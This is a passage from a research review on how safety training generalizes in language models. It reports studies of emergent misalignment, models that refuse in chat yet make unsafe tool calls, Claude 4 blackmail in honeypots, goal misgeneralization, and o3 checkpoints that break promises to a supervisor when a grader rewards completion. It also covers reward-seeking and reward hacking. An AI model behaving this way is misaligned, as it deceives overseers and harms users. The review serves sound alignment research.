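Other experiments found much weaker transfer from good examples. Researchers tried to train Qwen3-8B to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned elsewhere, a controlled version of the practical problem of teaching a model a task without side effects. Along with the bad advice, they trained the model on about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

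The added examples didn't prevent broad misalignment. Giving them more weight eventually did, but the model then learned the intended task less well. A better method used the same prompts in a different way. It added a penalty whenever the model's answers to those prompts drifted from the original model's answers:

loss = task loss + β × KL(new model, original model)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model close to its old behavior, while the examples apparently taught it the answers to particular questions.

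The examples of good behavior may also have been poor. They came from a dataset of preferred and rejected answers, and some were preferred only because the alternative was worse. A more diverse set of safety examples worked better, which fits the view that variety in training helps.

The same group trained a small Gemma model to confirm users' correct answers to greatest common divisor problems. The data contained no wrong answers from users, and the model began to agree with wrong answers too, even about capital cities and medicine. In mathematics, only examples that corrected users on the same kind of problem fixed this, while examples that corrected users about capitals did not.

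In a simpler experiment, a model learned to choose colors by a rule that applied to several categories of trigger words. Reversing the rule for one category made the model stop following it for all the others. Adding examples with one word from a second category mostly restored the rule for that word alone, while adding five words from that category also improved accuracy in categories outside the training data. Using five words also meant using five times as many examples, so variety may not be the only cause, but the result suggests that one instance can be too few for training to generalize.

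Wang and colleagues found it much easier to reduce misalignment with good examples. Retraining their insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1 percent. Retraining it instead on a similar number of good health answers reduced misalignment to 0.5 percent, but the model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

The order of training probably explains much of the difference. The OpenAI team stopped the bad training before introducing good examples. The Qwen experiment mixed good and bad examples throughout, with several times as many bad ones. A short return to a familiar default is also easier than preventing a change that most of the data reinforces.

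### Are narrow experiments a good guide?

Fine-tuning on one kind of data may exaggerate how easily behavior spreads. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 narrowly trained models, including six with emergent misalignment. They ran each model, before and after fine-tuning, on the first few words of unrelated web text and compared its internal states. The difference revealed the subject of the training even on this unrelated text. For instance, a model trained on risky financial advice was biased toward words such as "stocks" and "investments".

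An AI agent with access to these differences identified the general purpose of the training for 91 percent of the models, compared with 39 percent for an agent that could only question the models. Broad chat training left few or no such traces. Adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents substantially weakened the traces, and using equal amounts of the two mostly removed them. Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting, in which a model constantly prepares for its training topic because every example is about it.

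The essay *Narrow finetuning is different* adds that narrow training doesn't constrain most of a model's behavior. A general training mixture would penalize a model that recommended crimes to ordinary users, but a dataset of insecure code wouldn't. Emergent misalignment might therefore be rarer when bad examples are a small part of varied training.

There are reasons not to dismiss the narrow experiments, though. Customers often fine-tune models on narrow data, and the essay points out that even commercial post-training is much narrower than pretraining. Models have also become broadly misaligned after learning to cheat during realistic reinforcement learning. The beneficial-trait experiment is closer to commercial training than the insecure-code experiment in that 95 percent of its training was an ordinary mixture.

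### Does good behavior spread as easily as bad?

We can't answer this directly from the existing experiments. Most of the bad training used supervised fine-tuning on entirely bad data, while OpenAI's beneficial training used RL on data that was 5 percent good. The models also started from different points. A chat model that almost never recommends violence can get much worse, but the baseline for beneficial training already scored 0.940 on alignment questions, so it had less room to improve.

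Examples of good behavior may also carry less information than examples of bad behavior. Knowingly bad medical advice is strong evidence of a bad adviser. But an honest adviser, a vain one and one who only wants to keep the customer are all about equally likely to answer an easy question correctly, so under the Bayes formula a correct answer barely changes the odds. A case where honesty goes against the adviser's interests distinguishes them much better. This could explain why rewarding general helpfulness had so little effect, while rewarding specific traits under pressure had such a large one.

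The evidence suggests that, for familiar kinds of conduct, training selects a behavior the model already has. Nadaf found the relevant structure before the bad training began, and training on medical conversations improved behavior in coding. We don't yet know how many distinct situations it takes to select the right character. A developer could find out by repeating the health-only run with conversations drawn from 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 distinct situations, keeping the number of conversations and the grading the same, and measuring the gains outside health.

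Even if training only selects a character the model already has, ten situations might be too few to distinguish an honest assistant from one that is honest only about medicine. In that case, the gains from adding situations should level off early and be about as large on tests unlike the training conversations as on tests that resemble them. If the gains instead keep growing with the number of situations and appear mainly on tests that resemble the training conversations, the model is learning the behavior situation by situation.

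## Does good behavior carry over when the form of the situation changes?

Training on health conversations made OpenAI's model less likely to cheat on coding tasks, so good behavior can carry over to a very different topic. It may carry over less easily when the form of the situation changes. Kutasov and colleagues attribute blackmail by Claude 4 models largely to the models' safety training. That training was almost all chat, so the models had little practice in behaving well with access to a company's email.

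The three views lead to different predictions here. If variety drives transfer, training also has to vary the format, role and tools, and a thousand new topics in the same chat format won't help an agent much. If explanation drives transfer, a reason the model learned in a chat should still apply when it has tools. On the surface view, a refusal may be little more than a way to open a reply, so it could disappear when the model issues commands instead of writing replies. A few examples in the new form should then be enough to restore it.

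### Refusing in words and refusing in action

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how often a refusal in chat fails to carry over to tool use. They wrote harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. They posed each request as a plain chat and again with tools that could, for example, place a trade, open a patient record or change a grade. Fixed rules determined which tool calls were unsafe, such as a call that leaves a required approval blank. Their main measure covers only the requests that a model refused in chat:

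conditioned divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) / (requests refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B, for instance, refused 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat. When given tools, it made unsafe calls on 150 of those 289 requests, a divergence of 52 percent. The table gives percentages for all five models, and its last column is calculated from the team's other figures.

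| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 75 | 52 | 62 |
| Mistral 7B | 44 | 29 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76 | 23 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63 | 13 | 24 |
| Command R 7B | 67 | 10 | 14 |

A refusal in chat does make an unsafe call less likely, but for Qwen the difference is only ten points.

Some of the low rates reflect inactivity rather than good judgment. Command R used a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also used tools on 40 percent of harmless requests, compared with 83 percent for Llama.

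The chat versions never mention tools, while the other versions ask for specific ones, and this extra push to act could explain part of the difference. However, *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that violations also rise when the prompts are identical, so wording can't be the whole explanation.

Gupta and colleagues also examined a direction in each model's internal state that separates harmful from harmless chat requests. The signal along this direction was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and in all five a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented between 13 and 90 percent of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly because the model then made no call at all. A safety reminder in the system prompt reduced the divergence from 25 to 3 percent in Gemma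 and from 37 to 11 percent in Llama, but only from 25 to 23 percent in Mistral. Gemma and Llama could evidently identify most of these requests as harmful but needed a reminder to act on it, which fits the surface view, while Mistral's failure seems to have a deeper cause.

A model can also refuse and comply in the same run. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested how six leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, responded to attempts to extract protected data. In one run, a model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols while it queried clinical data and exported a document with forbidden settings. Even when the system prompt told the models to check authorization first, 219 runs, about 5 percent of the total, combined a refusal with a forbidden tool call. When the prompt encouraged tool use, 79 percent of GPT-5.2's refusals came with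 a forbidden call, compared with 7 percent of Claude's. Only the final message counted as the model's answer, so some of these models may have looked at the data and then decided to refuse.

Inactivity also made Claude look safer in these results. With a neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80 percent of runs and the other models in 21 to 33 percent, but Claude used no tools in 74 percent of its runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models were safe only 11 to 24 percent of the time. Showing that safety training carries over to agents therefore requires checking that the model still acts when it should.

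### Legitimate requests with hidden risks

Refusal is often the wrong response for an agent. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used 144 simulated tasks that mostly involve legitimate requests. In one, a user wants a patient's drug dose increased but doesn't specify the new dose. In another, a user with a nearly full disk asks the agent to delete some files and free as much space as possible. A good agent would look up the medical record in the first case and check which files matter in the second.

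All 19 open models that Plaut tested for safety did badly, typically acting at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. The four he went on to train did badly even though they had already been through safety training. He trained them with DPO on 72 of the tasks and tested them on the other 72, using a different judge from the one that had labeled the training data. After training, they were much safer on the new tasks.

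This is encouraging for a developer with a small budget. In the report's notation, I was only 72, while S could be as high as 351, the number of ways to pair the 27 attempts Plaut collected for each task. Training on a few dozen situations in the right form achieved what the original safety training had not. The improvement also lasted better than the gains from most refusal training. After further training for helpfulness, the models kept 84 percent of the safety gain, measured against models trained only for helpfulness. Plaut used LoRA throughout, which may have helped, since Guo and colleagues found that it slows the loss of safety.

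However, the models became less helpful as they became safer. Across all the training runs, a straight line relating the safety and helpfulness scores explained 77 percent of the variation. The training data included attempts that were both safe and helpful, for instance by gathering information and then offering the user clear options, but the models didn't learn to combine the two. They may partly have learned a general reluctance to act, which would carry over to almost any new task even if the models understood little about its risks.

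### Why safe conduct may be harder to transfer than skill

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that the failure is partly due to the nature of safety itself. They trained a small Llama model to imitate GPT-5.2 at customer-management tasks in a simulated browser. They did this once with GPT-5.2 given no safety instructions, and once with it given instructions such as to notify the user before saving personal information and to warn about invalid email addresses. The table shows how far the Llama model's actions differed from GPT-5.2's in each version.

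| Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With safety instructions | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Without safety instructions | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The student learned to imitate both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but it imitated the safe one much less accurately on new tasks. The same happened with a simulated drone flying to new targets, whose error was about six times as large when its teacher avoided danger zones.

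Their explanation uses the Lipschitz constant, which measures how sharply the right behavior can change when the task changes a little. If f(x) is the right behavior for task x, then

L = the largest possible value of |f(x) − f(y)| / |x − y|

taken over all pairs of different tasks. Suppose a learner handles each new task by copying what was right for the closest training task. If that task is at distance r, the error is at most L × r. To guarantee an error below ε everywhere, every possible task must have a training task within ε/L. The number of training tasks this takes grows roughly like (L/ε)^d when tasks vary in d respects. If safety triples L and d is 4, the learner needs 81 times as many tasks for the same guarantee.

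Slutzky and colleagues proved that in a simple control problem, safety requirements can increase L by any factor, although for some systems their theorem guarantees no increase. In simulations, L was consistently larger with safety requirements.

The landlord question has this property. If the landlord has agreed in writing that the tenant may sign for him, the text barely changes but the right answer may reverse. But in a representation where consent is a prominent feature, the two cases are far apart, so the change in the answer no longer looks sharp. The team suggests looking for representations that simplify the relationship between a task and its safe execution, and explanations might provide one. The student was given the task, the browser pages and past commands, so it apparently had to infer the safety rules from demonstrations. Giving it the rules and their purpose would test whether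 the difficulty comes from safety itself or from leaving out the reasons.

### Changing the form without changing the requests

Kutasov and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether training needs variety in form. They used RL to train an early version of Claude Sonnet 4, which had so far had only supervised training, on different mixtures of safety environments. The basic environments covered many topics but were similar in form. Most consisted of a harmful request or a jailbreak attempt from a user, with a short system prompt or none.

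For the augmented versions, the team left the user's request unchanged but added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts, including some meant to excuse the request. The tools were never useful for the request, and a human user was always present, so the model got no practice working as an agent. The augmented chats still looked quite different from the honeypots used for testing.

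Scores on the honeypots improved faster when the mixture included the augmented environments, but it is hard to tell how much faster. The text of the team's post gives no figures. The team writes in the introduction that this training "substantially reduced agentic misalignment", but calls the improvement "small but significant" in the results section. The more modest description is safer to rely on. A faster improvement also doesn't necessarily mean a better final model, since the slower run might catch up with more training.

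Still, the number of distinct requests was the same, so new requests can't explain the improvement. The improvement resembles the gains from irrelevant variation in the string-rewriting experiment and in agents that trained with distracting text. The post discusses the tools and system prompts together, so it's unclear how much each contributed. The system prompts may also have done more than vary the form. A prompt that offers an excuse for a harmful request gives the model practice in judging excuses, and honeypots contain many excuses for misconduct.

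Other results show that training doesn't have to match the form of the test. The difficult-advice chats contained no tools, yet they reduced misalignment on the same kind of honeypots to about 1 percent. OpenAI's midtraining documents had no significant effect on agents on average, so whether good behavior carries over to a new form can depend on the kind of training. Similarly, agents often fail to carry skills over to new environments, but *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports that training only with a computer sandbox also improved answers in plain text.

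### When a constant feature becomes a condition

If every training example shares some feature, the model can learn to behave well only when that feature is present, because the data fits that rule as well as it fits the general rule of behaving well with or without the feature. The feature could be a particular system prompt, the assistant's name or the absence of tools. A developer may never notice it.

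Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on about 10,000 responses that were both playful and in French. Every request began with the same instruction to be playful. When the researchers left out the instruction, the model largely stopped being playful, but it also largely stopped writing in French, which the instruction had never mentioned. Fixed sentences irrelevant to the task also weakened some trained behaviors. Replacing the single instruction with thousands of rewordings brought back most of the French.

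In this setup, dependence on a constant feature grew with more training data. Bayes' rule suggests why more examples with that feature at least shouldn't help. Suppose a general rule produces good behavior 99 percent of the time everywhere. A conditional rule does the same in plain chats, but produces good behavior only 78 percent of the time with tools, about how often Claude Sonnet 4 behaved well on the honeypots before the extra training. Even a million plain chats wouldn't change the odds between the two rules. Each good example with tools multiplies the odds of the general rule by 0.99/0.78, or about 1.27, so 20 of them multiply the odds by more than 100. Real networks don't learn this efficiently, but the calculation shows how a few examples without the constant feature can help more than any number with it.

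A dataset can easily have a high count of situations but little variety in format. If plain chats make up 95 percent of the dataset and five other formats share the rest equally, the effective number of formats is only 1.3, no matter how many topics the chats cover.

A model's behavior doesn't always come to depend on constant features of its training, though. When the same researchers trained a model to solve mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters, constant, irrelevant system prompts did no harm, and the two habits surprisingly spread even more widely. Each experimental condition had only one training run, and the models were small, so we can't yet predict which features a model's behavior will depend on.

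The effect also complicates research on emergent misalignment. Models trained on bad advice under Qwen's default system prompt appeared considerably less misaligned when the researchers tested them with a different, equally ordinary prompt. Some apparent resistance to bad training may therefore just result from testing models with a different prompt from the one used in training.

### Changing the topic while the form stays the same

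Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained pretrained models on requests about cybercrime and tested them on requests about violence and physical harm. They concluded that refusal of cybercrime does not transfer to violence, because after supervised fine-tuning the models still gave safe answers to only 39 to 42 percent of the violence prompts. If form were the main obstacle, refusals should have transferred well between these topics, since both were presented in ordinary chat.

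Their results suggest another explanation. The fine-tuned models did almost as badly on cybercrime, scoring at most about four points higher. They had barely learned to refuse, so there was little to transfer. The table shows the percentage of safe answers from Olmo 3 7B after other kinds of training. KTO learns from individual responses labeled good or bad instead of from pairs.

| Training | Cybercrime | Violence |
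| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.9 | 48.2 |
| DPO on cybercrime | 55.2 | 58.1 |
| KTO on cybercrime | 74.5 | 76.5 |
| SFT on synthetic answers about violence | 99.8 | 95.6 |

After KTO, the model was as safe on violence as on cybercrime. In the last row, a stronger model wrote the training answers, all of them about violence, and the trained model became almost perfectly safe on cybercrime too. Refusals seem to carry over easily between these topics once the model has learned to refuse, and the quality of the training answers made a large difference. However, the test contained no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would score as well as one with good judgment.

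A change of style was a bigger obstacle. Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarize informal Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. With DPO, a judge preferred its summaries to the human ones 89.9 percent of the time on Reddit and 58.1 percent on news. Training on a stronger model's synthetic summaries of Reddit posts raised the news figure to only 62.9 percent. Training on synthetic summaries of news raised it to 78.5 percent. A tenth of that data still raised it to 77.1 percent, so a small amount of news data helped more than better Reddit data.

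Good behavior learned from the same data can also carry over well or badly, depending on the training method. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) gave LLaMA-7B general instruction training, then trained versions of it on the same mixture of instruction and safety data using several methods. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered instead of refusing. PPO is the standard form of RL with a reward model, and ORPO combines learning from preferences with imitation of the preferred answers.

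| Method | Test set from the training source | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 1.9 | 12.6 | 2.6 |
| PPO | 6.1 | 18.0 | 0.4 |
| KTO | 4.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |
| ORPO | 7.4 | 39.0 | 50.1 |

On familiar requests, KTO did slightly better than PPO, and ORPO did slightly worse, but both did far worse than PPO on the other two collections. All four models rarely refused harmless requests, so blanket refusal doesn't explain the good results. The training data covered the same situations, so the number of situations can't explain the differences.

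The model trained only on general instruction data answered 91.4 percent of the harmful DataAdvisor requests. Janiak and colleagues count this as poor generalization by supervised fine-tuning, but that model had no safety data to generalize from. Their ranking of methods also conflicts with the results of Karouzos and colleagues, whose Olmo model became safer with KTO than with DPO. Neither study is a good basis for choosing one method over another.

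Safety classifiers face a similar problem. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that training them on more kinds of failure sometimes improved their detection of unseen kinds, but not consistently.

### What would settle the question

Most of these experiments changed the form only at test time. They show that good behavior in chat often doesn't carry over to tool use, but they don't show that varying the form in training would fix this. Kutasov and colleagues did vary the form in training, as did the researchers who reworded a constant instruction, and both found that it helped. Plaut's models were trained directly in the form used for testing. That worked, but it doesn't show that training on a mixture of forms prepares a model for a new one.

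Language is a large gap in the evidence. Karouzos and colleagues worked only in English, and none of these experiments tested whether a model that learned to decline the landlord's forgery in English would also decline it in Swahili. The experiments also didn't isolate the effect of who faces the dilemma.

A developer could separate the effect of more situations from the effect of more varied forms by training four models on 8,000 examples each. Two models would get 100 situations and two would get 4,000. Within each pair, one model would see only plain chats, while the other would see the same situations spread over chats, tool use, long tasks and different system prompts. The training answers would have to be equally good in all four sets and recommend the same actions. The tests would cover new situations in plain chat, familiar situations in a form that none of the models had seen, and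 new situations in that unseen form. They would also need harmless tasks that require action, to detect models that had only learned to do nothing.

If varying the topic is enough, the model trained on 4,000 situations in plain chat should do well on the unseen form. If the form has to vary too, the model trained on 100 situations in many forms should do better than the chat-only model on the unseen form, but worse on new situations in chat. Repeating the experiment with full explanations in every answer would test the other view, which predicts that the chat-only models would catch up. Adding just 50 examples with tools to the chat-only training sets would test the surface view. If that closed most of the gap on other tasks with tools, the models already had the right behavior and needed only a little practice using it with tools.

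## Does varied training teach the intended rule or a way to please the grader?

A model can behave well on every topic and in every form and still have learned the wrong rule. As with the cheese chats, more variety helps only if the intended rule and the wrong one lead to different behavior in some of the new situations.

### Moving the coin

Agents trained on enough levels of CoinRun play new levels well, but the coin is always at the right-hand end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had learned to move right, which earns the same reward as seeking the coin in every training level. The team calls this goal misgeneralization,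 in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

More levels of the same kind don't fix this. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin on the right reached the coin in only 59.1 percent of test levels. A program that moved right and jumped at random reached it in 55.5 percent, because the coin is often on the way. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned not to die or get stuck.

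Varying the coin's position worked much better, even in small amounts. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 percent of training levels, agents became far more likely to go for it, and more randomization helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins everywhere else too.

Other goals took more variation to correct. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, probably because heading for the corner still works fairly well when the cheese is near it. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that runs past a misplaced coin can lose the whole reward.

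In another maze, the target during training was a yellow diagonal line, and nothing in the training data indicated whether color or shape mattered. When the agents had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem at test time, they chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 training sequences in over 250 new environments and also point to salient features as a driver of agents' behavior there.

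These experiments support the variety view in a limited form. A few levels in which "get the coin" and "go right" led to different places were enough to correct the goal. A developer can do the same for conduct, for instance by adding cases that separate general honesty from honesty only when someone can check. But during reinforcement learning, a grader checks every case.

### A rule that fits every graded situation

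Reward-seeking means reasoning about what the grader will reward and acting on that, rather than doing the task as intended. A model might advise a tenant not to forge the landlord's signature because forgery would deceive the landlord, or because it expects a grader to score that advice highly. Both motives lead to the same advice as long as the grader rewards good advice. RL has no obvious equivalent of a level with the coin on the left to separate the two motives, since every training situation has a grader.

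Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means getting a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. A model can do either without the other. For example, if a coding model decides not to write the expected test answers into its program because a grader would probably catch this, it is reward-seeking but not reward hacking. Its good behavior could disappear once it concludes that no grader is present or that the grader is easy to fool.

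A model doesn't need any concept of reward to score well. In the extreme case, it could memorize a good action for every training situation. So one has to explain why training would favor reward-seeking over simply learning each task.

### How more environments could favor reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, offers an explanation in the form of a toy model. It sorts a language model's attempts into those that involve reward-seeking and those that don't. In environment i, the average reward is

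reward = pᵢ·rᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)·lᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of attempts with reward-seeking, rᵢ is the average reward of those attempts, and lᵢ is the average reward of the others. The post calls l the local skill because it comes from habits that suit one environment and may not help in others. The difference r − l is the skill gap.

All three quantities lie between 0 and 1. The toy model represents each as a sigmoid function of an underlying number, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), with p = σ(z), r = σ(x) and l = σ(y). If training moves these numbers in the direction that raises the reward, the post's assumptions lead to three equations:

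dzᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ · pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)(rⱼ − lⱼ)

dxᵢ/dt = a · Σⱼ Dᵢⱼ · pⱼ · rⱼ(1 − rⱼ)

dyᵢ/dt = b · Σⱼ Eᵢⱼ · (1 − pⱼ) · lⱼ(1 − lⱼ)

The first equation makes reward-seeking more common when it earns more than the alternative. The other two make each skill improve in proportion to how often the model uses it. The constants a and b, called learnabilities, determine how quickly practice improves each skill. C, D and E describe transfer. For example, Cᵢⱼ is how much a change in the tendency to seek reward in environment j carries over to environment i.

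In a single environment, reward-seeking can beat a local skill if it earns more from the start and the skill doesn't improve too fast, or if it starts with no advantage but improves quickly enough with practice to overtake the skill. Adding environments shifts the outcome toward reward-seeking if it transfers between them and local skills don't, because every environment then strengthens the same general tendency, while each local skill has to develop separately.

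A simplified case gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose there are n identical environments, the tendency to seek reward transfers fully between them, and local skills don't transfer at all. Let b = 1, let the local skill start at 0.5, and hold the reward-seeking skill at 0.8. If reward-seeking starts in a share p₀ of attempts, then solving the equations shows that it reaches half of all attempts before the local skill catches up if

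n > (1/p₀ + ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) − 2) / 0.83

If reward-seeking initially occurs in 10 percent of attempts, about 12 environments are enough. At 1 percent it takes about 120, and at 0.1 percent about 1,200. The post calls the smallest sufficient number of environments the critical diversity. In the post's simulations, the critical diversity also rises as the initial share of reward-seeking falls, roughly along a straight line on a log-log plot.

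Varied training tends to favor whatever strategy works across all the training situations. In the regression experiments, that strategy was the intended solution, and a learner above the diversity threshold found it. Here, a learner above the threshold also finds a general strategy, but it may not be one the developer wants.

### Does the toy model fit real training?

The post says its assumptions may be unrealistic. It treats each attempt as either reward-seeking or not, adds up transfer between environments, and assumes that a model could eventually get a perfect score either way. It also assumes that getting better at coding without thinking about the grader doesn't help a model when it does think about the grader. A more realistic version would let reward-seeking attempts use that coding skill too, which would make it easier for reward-seeking to win.

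The post also simulated up to 10,000 environments that differed in difficulty and similarity. Reward-seeking still increased with the number of environments, provided that it earned more reward on average than the local skills and transferred at least as well. But the post rescaled the distances between environments to keep the simulations manageable, so only the shape of the relationship is meaningful, and a developer can't use it to tell whether 500 environments are too many.

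Several comments on the post raise issues besides realism. One is that the toy model ignores how much effort each strategy takes. If reward-seeking works only by using skills specific to each environment, the extra reasoning about the grader may not be worth the effort. But if learning a separate skill for every environment takes a lot of effort and reward-seeking works everywhere, training might favor reward-seeking however rare it is at first.

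A more serious problem for predictions about alignment is that strategies other than reward-seeking also transfer. One commenter gave arithmetic as an example, and the post's author agreed that most of the abstract reasoning skills developers want would also count. The same equations could therefore describe a model that learns to work out what the user wants. Whether variety favors this strategy or reward-seeking depends on which gets more reward, and the toy model can't be used to determine that.

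The model also doesn't establish that reward-seeking leads to bad behavior. The author accepts that a reward-seeker could behave well in new situations, for instance by considering what a good grader would reward there. Whether it does depends on how it imagines a grader in a situation that has none.

### Testing equations for how traits spread

The first equation resembles one from population genetics. The Price equation relates the change in a trait's average level to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. In RL, reward takes the place of reproductive success. For a trait that each attempt either has or lacks, the covariance with reward is

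covariance = p(1 − p)(r − l)

With a skill gap of 0.3, this is about 0.003 when 1 percent of attempts have the trait and 0.075 when half do. Common traits therefore get a much stronger push than rare ones. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post by the research group Geodesic, describes such dynamics as rich-get-richer and examines how they depend on a model's state before RL.

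*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) first tested the Price equation on a very simple learner that chose from a fixed list of actions. The researchers gave some actions a trait that had no effect on reward but was either more common or less common among good actions. The trait spread when it was associated with high reward and declined when it was associated with low reward, and the equation tracked both changes very well. A trait that no action displayed couldn't spread. Reward-seeking could thus become more common without causing higher rewards, for example if the long, careful attempts that earn high rewards also happen to mention the grader more often.

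The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adds evidence from larger-scale training. It predicts how behaviors change during RL from how common they are beforehand and how far their reward exceeds the average. The product of these two quantities equals the covariance above. A related equation predicts how much the reward will rise from the spread of rewards among a model's attempts. After the developers fitted its one constant on a single run, its predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. The developers also used such predictions to reduce unwanted habits, such as unnecessary formatting. This supports the general approach, but predicting gains in reward or changes in formatting is much easier than predicting a change in motives.

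*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it across several RL pipelines.

Adding environments often means more training too, but in the toy model, variety could favor reward-seeking even if compute stayed the same. If a developer divides the same compute among ten times as many environments, each local skill gets a tenth of the practice, while a tendency that transfers fully gets as much total reinforcement as before. The critical number in the worked case doesn't change, although a short run may end before reward-seeking has become common.

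This is only a prediction of the toy model, and evidence that equations can track traits during training is not enough to establish it. A direct test requires runs that differ only in the number of environments, and a way to measure reward-seeking.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model's written reasoning can leave out thoughts about its grader or include ones that don't affect its behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether the models' behavior changed too.

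The team used synthetic document fine-tuning. One copy of the model trained on documents describing, for example, a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users who prefer ordinary loops. A second copy trained on documents with these preferences reversed. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens. The documents described what the grader and users preferred but never how an AI behaved, so that the model couldn't imitate an example.

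Naming only the grader's preference would have made the results ambiguous. A model that learns that graders like list comprehensions might assume that users like them too, and write them to please users. Opposing preferences remove this explanation. If f is the feature in question, the measure is

gap = logit(rate of f when the grader wants f and users don't) − logit(rate of f when users want f and the grader doesn't)

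where logit(q) = ln(q/(1 − q)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The team checked the method on three models it had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader, possibly because the original model already did. The method also detected models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. In one model, the difference in the use of list comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the grader's favor, but in another it rose only from 2 to 15.

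Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader, though the increase was clear on some tasks and small or uncertain on others. Results for pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints hadn't simply become better at acting on whatever the documents described.

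Coding style is harmless, so the team repeated the test with honesty. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and others learned the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, and the last column is calculated from these rates.

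| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did in the 87 percent condition. Teaching it that the grader rewards honesty was what changed its behavior. A second test, in which a model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

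This is strong evidence that a model's honesty can depend on its beliefs about the grader, and that this dependence can grow during RL. The honesty documents described scenarios much like the test, so the effect may be smaller in less similar situations. The experiment also doesn't test whether variety was the cause, because the later checkpoints had more RL of every kind and the team never varied the number of environments. The result fits the toy model, but a few coding environments with exploitable graders could also have produced most of the effect.

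### An attempt to repeat the result on Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after its final stage of RL. In that stage, automatic checks such as unit tests determine the reward. The effect did not appear. This was a course project rather than a large study, but vigji released the code, documents and test outputs, so other researchers can check it.

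Several things could explain the difference. OpenAI's run was very probably much longer and more varied than Olmo's. Unlike OpenAI's model, Olmo went through supervised fine-tuning and DPO before this stage, which may have made other habits more common. In the toy model's terms, Olmo might have started with less reward-seeking, trained on fewer environments, or had less to gain from thinking about graders.

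The measurement could also have failed. Højmark and colleagues fully fine-tuned the o3 checkpoints on their documents, whereas the Olmo project released adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Even in the original experiments, models often failed to recall the documents on some tasks. If Olmo learned the facts but didn't recall them while coding, the test would find no reward-seeking even if there was some.

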